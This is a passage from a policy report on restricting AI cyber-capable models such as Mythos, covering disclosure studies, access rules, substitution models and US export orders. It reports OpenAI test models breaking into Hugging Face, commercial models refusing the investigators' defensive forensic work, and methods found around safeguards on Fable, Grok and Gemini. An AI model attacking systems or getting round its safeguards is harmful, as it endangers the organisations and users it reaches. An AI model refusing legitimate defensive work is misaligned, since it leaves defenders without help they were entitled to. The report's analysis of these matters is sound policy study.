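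Mosk also checked whether Chinese companies had begun hiding flaws, which would make the members look better by comparison. Chinese disclosures rose from 157 a month to 193 after the launch. Flaws that the Chinese authorities kept out of every database would not appear in public data, but there is no sign that the policy changed.

Two of Mosk's other results suggest a smaller effect. The members, unlike the Chinese companies, could also use Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. Accounting for this lowers Mosk's estimate of Mythos Preview's effect to about 63%. That figure may be slightly low, because some partners were already using Mythos in March and Mosk attributes that month's increase to Opus 4.6.

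Mosk also compared the members with 26 large companies outside China, including Oracle, Intel and Adobe, up to the end of May, and found an increase of only about 40%. Two months may have been too short for the full effect to appear. Some of the 26 may also have been among the 40 or more organisations that Anthropic didn't name, in which case the comparison would understate the effect. Access to Mythos very probably led members to disclose many more flaws, but the "more than doubled" figure comes from comparing them with companies that had none of Anthropic's models.

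### Fixes and outside researchers

The extra discoveries did not slow the repair of disclosed flaws. Mosk measured how long software makers took to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to the makers. The members did not slow down relative to other companies, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The projects that package Linux for users also kept up, releasing fixes in a median of one day.

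However, these figures exclude flaws still waiting for a fix. Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, while the 13 organisations in the study disclosed only about 470 extra flaws a month. The two counts cover different groups, but the difference is large enough that members may have a long queue of unpublished flaws, as open-source maintainers do.

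Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos and often earn their money from bug bounties. Among those who had worked only on members' code in 2024, reports of flaws in that code fell by 57% compared with researchers who had not worked on it, though some of the decline may have begun before the launch. These same researchers reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China, and they were no more likely to stop working.

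If these researchers moved because Mythos had made it harder to be the first to find flaws in members' software, Glasswing also helped companies outside it. But the 57% is easy to misread, because outsiders as a whole sent the members more reports, about 54 a month per member, up from 18. Most of the increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024. The study does not measure whether the specialists who moved earned less.

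### A smaller share exploited, but the same number

Publishing a flaw can help attackers, so more disclosures could have led to more attacks. Mosk checked two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of members' flaws by a month after publication. After the launch, that share fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese companies. The number of members' flaws exploited within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 per month.

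These results are consistent because the share exploited depends on how many flaws the members publish. Suppose they publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, or 1.4%. The members then use Mythos and publish 2,800, and attackers again exploit 14. The share falls by 0.9 points, to 0.5%, but the number of exploited flaws stays the same because attackers were not using the additional 1,800.

The exploited share would probably have fallen even if Mythos had prevented nothing. Many zero-days become public because somebody notices attackers exploiting them, but a model that searches code mostly finds flaws that nobody is exploiting. Adding thousands of these flaws to the total lowers the exploited share almost automatically.

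Researchers published exploit code for many of the additional flaws, but attackers apparently did not use it. This counts against the fear that more disclosure leads directly to more attacks, at least while attackers have limited time and plenty of older flaws to choose from.

Mosk's data do not show that Glasswing prevented attacks. If members were fixing flaws that attackers would soon have used, the number of zero-day attacks should eventually fall. But the members together have only about four a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year. Many of the zero-days that attackers used in that period were also ready before the launch. The data rule out a doubling of the number of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

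The study's one-month figures cover flaws published up to August. The weights of GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview, became public only at the end of that month, so the study mostly describes a period when defenders had the better tools. The increase in AI-assisted attacks that British and American agencies reported in the autumn came largely after that period.

Anthropic chose the members because the world depends on their software, and such companies tend to have large security teams. A small manufacturer with the same model might have found just as many flaws but fixed few of them. Mosk also had no data on when customers installed the fixes, so the study cannot show how much safer customers' computers became. It also could not compare Glasswing with a public release of the same model, because there was none. Supporters of restriction can point to the flaws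 that members removed during their head start, while opponents can reply that other companies would also have removed more flaws if they had the model.

### Complaints and replies

Mosk likens Glasswing to an export control imposed by a private company. Anthropic decided which organisations could search their software with the best available tool, and those it left out had nobody else to appeal to. Anthropic's October rules let it narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, but to the same company. OpenAI's objective criteria make its decisions more predictable, but it writes the criteria and judges who meets them.

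One reply to this complaint is that somebody had to choose quickly. A public body might have taken months to set up, and the head start was likely to last only months. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation with public and private members might eventually take over this work. Such an organisation would answer the complaint better than the Specialized Access arrangement, which gives the US government a role in deciding, for example, whether a European power company may use the strongest tools to test its grid.

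Even approved defenders depend on a company that can change its prices or rules. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders cannot safely rely on a few developers for access, and should also be able to use open-weight models. A hospital group that builds its security checks around Mythos could lose them during an incident if Anthropic suspended its account by mistake.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software are in a weaker position than large companies. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that companies with approved accounts rely on open-source projects that have no corporate security budget. The maintainers of these projects receive reports from other people's tools, often without having those tools themselves.

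Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to help open-source projects. Anthropic let maintainers apply for access from the start and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source developers, paid in Claude credits. OpenAI had offered free security scans to more than 1,000 open-source projects by April.

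Discussing Glasswing in October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It began offering free, regular scans by its strongest models to open-source projects, and promised to send engineers to help operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

Independent researchers could apply to use Mythos under the new Defense Access tier only from October, six months after the launch partners got access. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available to anyone for more than a month, so the advantage that vetting was meant to protect had ended before these researchers could apply.

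The complaint about other countries applies less since the June expansion, but Chinese companies are still excluded, which also affects people outside China. Tenda and TOTOLINK, two of the Chinese companies with the most disclosed flaws, make routers. Attackers often exploit flaws in such routers and in cameras to build large networks of infected devices that can attack targets anywhere. If a Chinese manufacturer cannot search its code with the best model, its foreign customers also go without the fixes.

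Chinese law provides a strong argument for the exclusion, though, because it requires companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. A manufacturer that used Mythos to find hundreds of flaws would have to tell the Chinese state about them long before it could fix them all. The same problem would arise if Anthropic searched the products itself, because the manufacturer would have to pass on any flaws Anthropic reported to it.

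Outsiders also struggle to check the developers' claims. TechRadar could not verify OpenAI's figures on how often its models complete requests. In May Anthropic withheld the details of most of its partners' findings to protect users who did not yet have fixes. That doesn't explain why it cannot publish the number of flaws each member has found and fixed, or why most members' names are secret, although some may have asked for this to avoid attracting attackers. If Anthropic named them, researchers could compare companies that had access with similar ones that didn't, instead of relying on manufacturers in China.

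## The argument that restriction leaves the capability with attackers

Opponents of restriction argue that when a developer withholds a model, the most dangerous attackers will find a replacement, while many hospitals, small companies and volunteers will not. If they are right, restriction denies the capability to many defenders while the attackers it was meant to stop still have it.

### Saxe's case for wide access

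On 1 July, Saxe (2026) argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers can use open-weight models instead of closed ones. According to Saxe, open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, and an attacker can remove their safeguards and train them further for hacking, which may make them more useful for attacks than a better closed model. Saxe also argued that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because developers employ teams to detect attackers and cut off their access.

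Saxe then argues that defenders would gain more from the same tool. They far outnumber attackers and own far more computing hardware. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. And they have more reason to change their habits because they are losing, whereas skilled and well-funded attackers can already break into any organisation they choose. As evidence, Saxe notes that AI has been able to help people write fraudulent messages for several years, but this has not transformed how criminals work.

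Saxe wants developers to offer their strongest cyber abilities widely through closed models, while watching for abuse and responding to it quickly. Saxe also wants American companies to publish more open-weight models, mainly because organisations in democratic countries may otherwise come to run most of their AI on Chinese models, which would be executing commands on their servers. Saxe concedes that American open weights would also strengthen attackers whom nobody can monitor, but considers dependence on China a far greater danger. Saxe estimates neither risk, so a reader can accept the case for wide access to closed models without accepting the case for open weights.

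The argument holds only if attackers can use substitutes more easily than defenders can. Restriction does defenders very little harm if everyone can easily get a substitute, and it stops attackers too if nobody can. An open-weight model doesn't obviously favour either side, because a hospital can download it as easily as a criminal can. The hospital may lack the hardware or staff to run it, or have a rule against Chinese software, but a petty criminal may lack the hardware as well.

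### The Hugging Face break-in

Supporters of wide access often cite what happened after OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, so that they could reconstruct the attack, list the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. The agents had to read real attack commands and exploit code. The staff first tried leading models through commercial services, but the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked their requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. The analysis sent none of the attacker's data, or the passwords and keys it referred to, outside the company.

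Hugging Face did not name the commercial models at first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the company identified them in a longer account on 27 July as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact. The evidence for the refusals is Hugging Face's own account, which does not give the number of requests the models refused.

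David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, concluded that developers have no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models readily perform. "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security," Sacks wrote, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion, advising defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own machines. It added that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

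The case is much stronger evidence against crude refusals than against withholding a model like Mythos. The investigators needed a model that would read hostile material, not the strongest one available, and GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being months behind the best closed models. The intruder is also a poor example of an attacker who has a substitute for a restricted model, since it consisted of a developer's own models, running with fewer refusals for a test.

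Vetted access might have solved the problem, but not easily. In July Anthropic's verification programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models, not Fable, and required users to let the company retain their data. PromptArmor, which sells AI security products, objects in *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* that records of a break-in can contain passwords and customer information, which many organisations will not let an outsider keep.

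Anthropic has since partly met these complaints by allowing such investigations with Mythos under its Defense Access tier. It also says it is trying to reduce how often its ordinary safeguards wrongly block people writing secure code. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack. But a company that applies to Anthropic only after a break-in may wait two days for a decision, and this intrusion lasted four days.

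### Who finds a substitute first

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models the argument mathematically. Each group that lacks the withheld AI model looks for a substitute, and its chance of finding one is the same every week. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). The rate combines every route to a substitute, including theft, copying, resold accounts and foreign releases.

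Releasing the model gives it to everyone immediately. By time t, this has made a difference only to those who would otherwise still be waiting. If the ability is worth q to a group, release therefore adds, on average,

q × e^(−λt)

Commey uses illustrative rates for finding a substitute of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who would wait about a year on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who would wait almost a year and a half. Opportunistic attackers hardly look for substitutes, so their rate is close to zero. If the ability is worth the same to everyone (q = 1), the position after one year is as follows.

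| Group | Rate (λ) | Chance of already having a substitute | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | About 0% | Nearly 1 |

Releasing an AI that finds software vulnerabilities helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers if it is equally useful to both groups and attackers find substitutes faster. Whatever the release date, a larger share of defenders than of these attackers would otherwise still lack a comparable tool.

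The result may not hold if the ability is more useful for attack than for defence. In a fuller version of the model, Commey assumes a usefulness of 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders. After a year, release still adds slightly more to defenders (0.47 against 0.43), but after six months it adds slightly more to the attackers (0.68 against 0.67). The order changes at about seven months. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, so with these numbers defenders would gain no more than sophisticated attackers during the short period that a restriction now lasts.

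The rates are assumptions. Commey says nobody has measured how long either group takes to obtain a substitute, and that the lag between two models' release dates does not measure this. For example, Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, so many people who could download it could not run it.

### Opportunistic attackers

The defenders' larger gain does not settle whether to release the capability, mainly because of the bottom row of the table. Judging a release means multiplying each group's gain by the good or harm it does with each unit of ability, then adding the lasting harm of a release that nobody can undo. If each unit does as much good among defenders as it does harm in either group of attackers, release would produce 0.50 units of good and 1.39 of harm, even before counting the lasting harm. For the good to equal the harm, defenders would have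 to turn the ability into protection about 2.8 times as effectively as attackers turn it into damage.

Saxe argues, in effect, that defenders could do this because of their numbers and their control of the code. That is plausible for companies that search and repair their own software. It is much less plausible for open-source projects, where maintainers had by November fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported. Nobody has measured the ratio for defenders as a whole.

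Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, doubts that defenders can keep up, arguing in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Zhang (2026) gives another reason in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, which is that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to fully trust in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. A criminal who tries an AI-written exploit on a hundred companies can ignore 95 failures, but a hospital can't install a patch that has a 5% chance of stopping its scanners.

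Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, replies that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. That is true of a repaired browser, which updates itself on most people's computers, but less true of a badly configured server, which somebody has to find and correct on each network. Neither Hugging Face nor SaferAI is neutral, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models and SaferAI campaigns for stricter safeguards.

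A better reply from opponents of restriction is that the bottom row goes out of date. The near-zero rate holds only while opportunistic attackers cannot get a comparable model. They can download one for free now that Z.ai has published GLM-5.3, so continuing to withhold Mythos Preview would deny them little capability.

But defenders can use the same free model, so they would also gain little from the release of Mythos Preview. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute independently and acknowledges that the analysis cannot represent an event that supplies everyone at once. The publication of a strong open-weight model is such an event, and it removes most of the difference in waiting times on which the argument depends. Theft and resold accounts could still give some attackers an earlier start, and defenders could be slower to start using the new model.

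People on both sides often don't say which attackers they mean. Saxe writes mostly about skilled teams that can already break in anywhere, while Papadatos is thinking of criminals who attack hospitals. Zhang recommends that developers specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time before they test a model. Specifying the attacker would help in this debate too, because a restriction that is effective against a teenager can be useless against an intelligence service.

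### The chance that a head start works

A few months' delay is useful only if defenders use it. Commey calculates how often they would finish in time. Suppose a developer gives approved defenders a model now and releases it to the public after a period τ. The defenders put their protection in place at a rate of μ per year, so they take 1/μ years on average. The head start works if they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

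The chance that the defenders finish during a brief moment dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up every moment from 0 to τ gives

∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part, μ/(μ + λ), is the chance that defenders would win a race without a time limit. The second part is the chance that one side finishes before the public release.

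Suppose, for illustration, that defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and that the head start also lasts six months (τ = 0.5). At Commey's rate for sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95), the chance of success is about 0.52. If attackers instead take an average of 5.5 months, the middle of AISI's range, to find a substitute, λ rises to about 2.18 and the chance falls to 0.42. The next table starts from this second case and changes one assumption at a time.

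| Assumption changed | Chance that the head start works |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| The developer never releases the model publicly | 0.48 |
| Defenders work twice as fast (three months on average) | 0.62 |
| Defenders work at a quarter of the speed (two years on average) | 0.14 |

Even a permanent restriction helps only slightly, because attackers usually find a substitute soon after the first six months. Doubling defenders' speed helps much more. A developer that wants its restriction to protect people should therefore focus on getting fixes written and installed, and extend the restriction only if defenders are using the time. Commey similarly recommends tying the length of a head start to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of important open-source projects covered, rather than to a date.

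The formula may understate the benefit of restriction because it treats a substitute as equally likely to appear in any week, including the first. Open-weight developers have recently followed closed ones at fairly regular intervals. If a substitute always arrived after exactly 5.5 months and attackers had no earlier route, defenders who needed six months on average would finish in time in 60% of cases, not 42%. The figure would fall again if an attacker stole the model in the second week.

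The formula also describes only defenders who have the model, and Mosk's study of Glasswing did not measure how quickly the members' customers were protected. Anthropic says the people who defend critical infrastructure and open-source software have decades of experience but are severely short of resources. For them, two years may be a more realistic average than six months. An opponent of restriction can fairly say that a head start with a one-in-seven chance of success is a poor reason to deny everyone else the tool. A supporter can answer that these defenders would also be slow to protect themselves after a public release, and would face more attackers.

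### Four ways to release a model

Commey compares four policies by adding up each one's benefits and harms over time. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the model and decides who may use it. Under a defenders-first policy, selected defenders get the model before the developer publishes the weights. Under the other two, the developer publishes the weights at once, either with safeguards or with hardly any restrictions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen assumptions, including the attackers' speed, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the harm from being unable to recall the model.

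| Policy | When it does best | Share of combinations in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe opportunistic misuse, and sophisticated attackers who find substitutes slowly | 18.3% |
| Defenders first, then open weights | Fairly high misuse, but large benefits from eventual wide access | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse, quick substitutes and many defenders who each add something | 43.6% |
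| Open weights with few restrictions | Very low misuse, so safeguards mostly get in the way of honest users | 6.8% |

When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, controlled access came first in 32.3% of combinations and safeguarded open weights in 33.4%. These shares are not probabilities. With Commey's preferred starting values, the defenders-first policy narrowly beat safeguarded open weights. The best head start for defenders in that case was 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so that figure is not a recommendation.

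In this model, whether controlled access comes first depends more on how much damage opportunistic attackers would do than on how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Controlled access came first in only 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the highest quarter. It came first in 25.3% when sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes and in 12.9% when they were fastest. Opponents of restriction concentrate on this second factor, although it had the smaller effect.

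Safeguarded open weights do well partly because Commey assumes that the safeguards deter many casual criminals, even though experts can remove them. The starting assumption is that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, but current models give little support for that figure. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tests, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks either. A model that refuses nothing belongs in the bottom row of the table, even if its developer calls it safeguarded.

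None of the four policies quite matches Saxe's proposal for closed models. Under Commey's version of controlled access, most defenders have to look for a substitute, whereas Saxe wants them to use the closed model itself from the first day, with the developer watching for abuse. Defenders would then not have to wait, and the developer could still cut off criminals. The weak results for controlled access therefore don't count against Saxe's proposal, nor do the good results for open weights support it.

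Commey also warns against trusting developers to choose the best policy for the public. A company that sells access to a closed model profits from keeping it closed, whether or not this gives defenders any advantage. Publishing is profitable for a company that wants its model to become an industry standard, even though the misuse harms other people.

### Do attackers avoid monitored services?

Much of the case for offering closed models widely depends on monitoring. Many attackers use monitored services, although Saxe expects them to stay away, which would mean that wide access does little harm. Anthropic's *Security* page summarises a September 2026 report on operations the company had disrupted over eight months, all by people trying to use Claude for malicious purposes. The ransomware affiliates whose server SOCRadar discovered were also using commercial models. Happe and colleagues examined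 misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mostly used the models to gather information, write and correct malware, and compose deceptive messages. They rarely used them for new kinds of attack.

These reports include only the people the companies caught. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer will not appear in them, so nobody knows what share of attackers avoid monitoring.

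The evidence weakens Saxe's premise more than the conclusion. A developer can close the accounts of criminals who use its monitored service and warn their victims, but it can do neither when criminals run a model on their own machines. Safeguards on closed models also fail. The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of general methods for getting around the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a developer can repair a safeguard on its own service once it learns of the weakness. So attackers' use of closed services is a reason to prefer monitored access over open weights, and a weaker reason to limit access to a short list of approved organisations.

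Monitoring can expose defenders' confidential information to the service provider. A company that searches its own code through somebody else's service reveals its unrepaired flaws, and an investigator may reveal stolen passwords. Commey suggests two ways to help such users in an emergency. Operators of critical systems could keep an approved model on their own machines, without the developer publishing it. Developers could also offer identified investigators an emergency mode, limited to a single case, with tamper-evident records that somebody reviews afterwards.

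Refusals are less precise than monitoring. In June the US government suspended two Anthropic models after someone found a way around their safeguards. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues write in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) that the method was reportedly to ask a model to read a program and fix its flaws. Katie Moussouris argued in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that no remedy would leave the model as useful to defenders. Other experts feared that companies would remove abilities defenders already relied on. This is a strong objection to punishing developers for every failure of their safeguards, but a weaker one to withholding a model for a few months, since approved users can still ask it to fix flaws.

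### A release that nobody can undo

A developer canntake back model weights once it has published them, as Zhang stresses, and this is an objection to Saxe's call for more open weights. It doesn't apply to the call for wide hosted access, which a developer can withdraw the same day. When the consequences are uncertain, this is a reason to wait before publishing weights, even if publication looks slightly better on average, because waiting leaves both choices open.

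One reply is that the irreversible step may already have happened. Commey considers a hostile state that has a comparable model. Withholding another model does not reduce that state's capability and may deprive defenders of a useful tool, so the developer needs another reason to withhold it, such as preventing misuse by people who still lack that capability.

Two models are "comparable" only with respect to a particular task. Commey notes that one model may replace another for finding flaws but not for running a whole intrusion. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos 5 at finding and triggering known flaws but was well behind at writing exploits. Publishing Mythos 5 in August would therefore have given attackers little new help with finding and triggering known flaws, but a good deal with writing exploits.

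The comparison is further complicated because results also depend on the harness. Riegler and colleagues gave a very small model a pipeline of hand-built checks and a collection of known exploits, and it found all nine flaws that they had planted in a program. Without those components, the same model caused no crash through any of the nine. This test is far from a search of real software, but it shows why restricting one model may achieve less than its developer expects. The paper calls such restriction "necessary but not sufficient". It also shows that replacing a restricted model can take skilled work as well as a download, which is an obstacle for opportunistic attackers until someone publishes a finished harness.

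### Should research tools be open?

Many harnesses come from university researchers and security testers, who have a long tradition of publishing their tools. They argue that defenders need to practise against realistic attacks, that students cannot learn to stop techniques they have never tried, and that other researchers can check a result only if they can run the program. Happe and colleagues cite two earlier studies that concluded universities should teach hacking, with safeguards such as supervision, codes of conduct and certificates. In the 2010s, researchers made a similar case against export controls on hacking software, complaining that the rules would obstruct routine work.

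The argument from SATAN and Metasploit is that publishing them did not lead to disaster, but those tools could do roughly the same things a year after release unless someone added to them. An AI harness can become much more powerful when its user connects it to a newer model. Happe and colleagues mention a research prototype called cochise, whose success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. A researcher could correctly judge such a tool harmless when it is published, and that judgment could be out of date within a year.

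Criminals have already taken advantage of this openness. The best-known case is Artex, the free framework behind many of the autumn's attacks. Happe and colleagues report that someone used another open-source harness to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance without human direction. Publishing the code also lets an attacker see how its safeguards work and remove them. But keeping the code secret offers less protection than it used to, because AI models can now work out what a program does from the version that users run.

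Happe and colleagues suggest a compromise modeled on biology. Review boards could assess dangerous security tools before publication, as they do for experiments on dangerous germs, and a system that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself would stay in an isolated laboratory. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits. A biological laboratory is expensive to set up, while anyone can copy a harness and run it with a rented model at very little cost. A review board could delay a university's tool, but it could not stop an anonymous programmer from publishing a similar one.

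A board could still distinguish between harnesses by whom they help most. A harness that checks whether a known flaw is present helps a small company more than it helps a criminal, who can just try the exploit. A harness that breaks into networks, steals passwords and moves on without supervision saves the criminal weeks of work. Researchers could publish the first kind in full. For the second, they could publish the method and results but give the working program only to people who can show they have permission to attack the systems they are testing.

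## Export controls, executive orders and proposals to limit open models

Governments tried to control hacking tools, mainly through export law, long before AI could write them. In June 2026, the US used export law again, this time against two AI models.

### The Wassenaar controls

During the Arab Spring, the public learned that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France responded in 2013 by negotiating controls on "intrusion software" through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 41 countries coordinate their export rules for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that such a control requires exporters to get a government licence but does not ban exports. It has no legal force until a member country writes it into its own rules.

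The definition covered software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections, and either takes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. An exploit for the office program that stores visitors' names would meet this definition. The negotiators did not want to stop researchers from discussing such exploits, so they left intrusion software itself uncontrolled. Instead, they controlled the tools for creating, delivering and operating it, and the technical knowledge for developing it.

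Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, objected that defensive products use the same techniques as intrusion software. An early firewall for Windows installed itself by altering how Windows ran, and engineers use a Microsoft library that works similarly to repair running programs. The controls would also have covered programs that generate exploits automatically, which researchers were developing to help decide which flaws to fix first. Bratus and colleagues suggested controlling software that secretly sends a user's data to someone else, because surveillance depends on that step and most security research does not.

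The US Commerce Department made the problem worse in 2015 by proposing a rule broader than the international text. Companies would have needed licences to export commercial penetration-testing products, and researchers might have needed one to show an exploit to a foreign colleague. The department withdrew the proposal after many objections. American negotiators then tried to narrow the international text, failing in 2016 but succeeding in December 2017. The new text exempts technical knowledge that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

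Katie Moussouris, who advised the US delegation, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that under the old text, paperwork could have delayed the response to WannaCry by days or weeks. That delay was hypothetical. Moussouris also says every member except the US had already adopted the controls, but a researcher in Britain, one of those members, stopped most of WannaCry's spread on the first day. The work researchers avoided because they were unsure of the law may have been a greater loss, but it is hard to measure.

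The American version of the controls depends more on who receives a tool and why. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) that companies can send controlled tools to banks and hospitals in most countries without a licence. They lose this exemption if they have reason to know that the recipient will use the tool to break into systems without permission. The export rules do not cover software that is available to the public. This exclusion protects researchers who publish their work, but it also makes the rules poorly suited to restricting open-weight models.

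### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

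The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports David Sacks's account that Anthropic had declined an earlier White House request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. It also reports that, on the day Fable came out, UK AISI announced "substantial progress" towards a much broader bypass. This gave the government some independent reason to doubt the safeguards, but nobody has established that AISI's work influenced the order.

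Anthropic replied that the reported method had revealed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so withdrawing a model over a narrow one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

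Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that more than 40 people had signed by the evening of 14 June, including Moussouris, Chris Wysopal, the computer scientist Paul Vixie and Joe Levy, head of the security company Sophos. Nearly 150 had signed by the 16th. The signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers. Stamos told Axios, "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research."

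A European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners. Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Two leading French politicians urged Europeans to support domestic developers such as Mistral.

### How access returned

The Commerce Department partly reversed the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which the department's letter described as "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned for users worldwide the next day. Mythos remained restricted, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

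Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that nobody outside knew exactly what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly about foreign users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. If it blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

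Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, a cost that Moussouris had predicted.

### Was using the model an export?

Export law clearly applies if a company sends controlled equipment to another country. It also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But a foreign engineer who uses Fable sees only its answers, not the weights, which stay on the servers.

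Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the government had a plausible legal basis but doubts that remote use counts as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it. A control on the weights would be much easier to defend, but it would not have affected Fable's ordinary users and would have kept some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from fixing the safeguards.

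The government could argue that access lets a foreign company copy the model by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that a determined engineer can also partly reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that users run, yet the rule on deemed exports does not cover that version. Another theory is that some of the model's answers, such as a working exploit, are controlled technology. That might justify blocking those answers, but the letter restricted the whole model.

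The letter also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, yet it barred foreigners from every country, including close allies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented, since the department normally uses such letters to stop sales to particular buyers.

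Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. A week later the department lifted the controls. This restored access but did not settle whether the department could impose them again, so companies have to plan for another order. Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that an American business could break such a rule indirectly, for example if its sales software sends a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

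### A hosted model and its open rivals

The order did little to keep attackers from getting the help that had alarmed the government. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found them too. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K2.7, publishes its models' weights, so a criminal could have had the same help from a model that the Commerce Department could not restrict. Anthropic had a strong interest in making the bypass look harmless, but the signatories of the open letter also said that other models had the same weakness.

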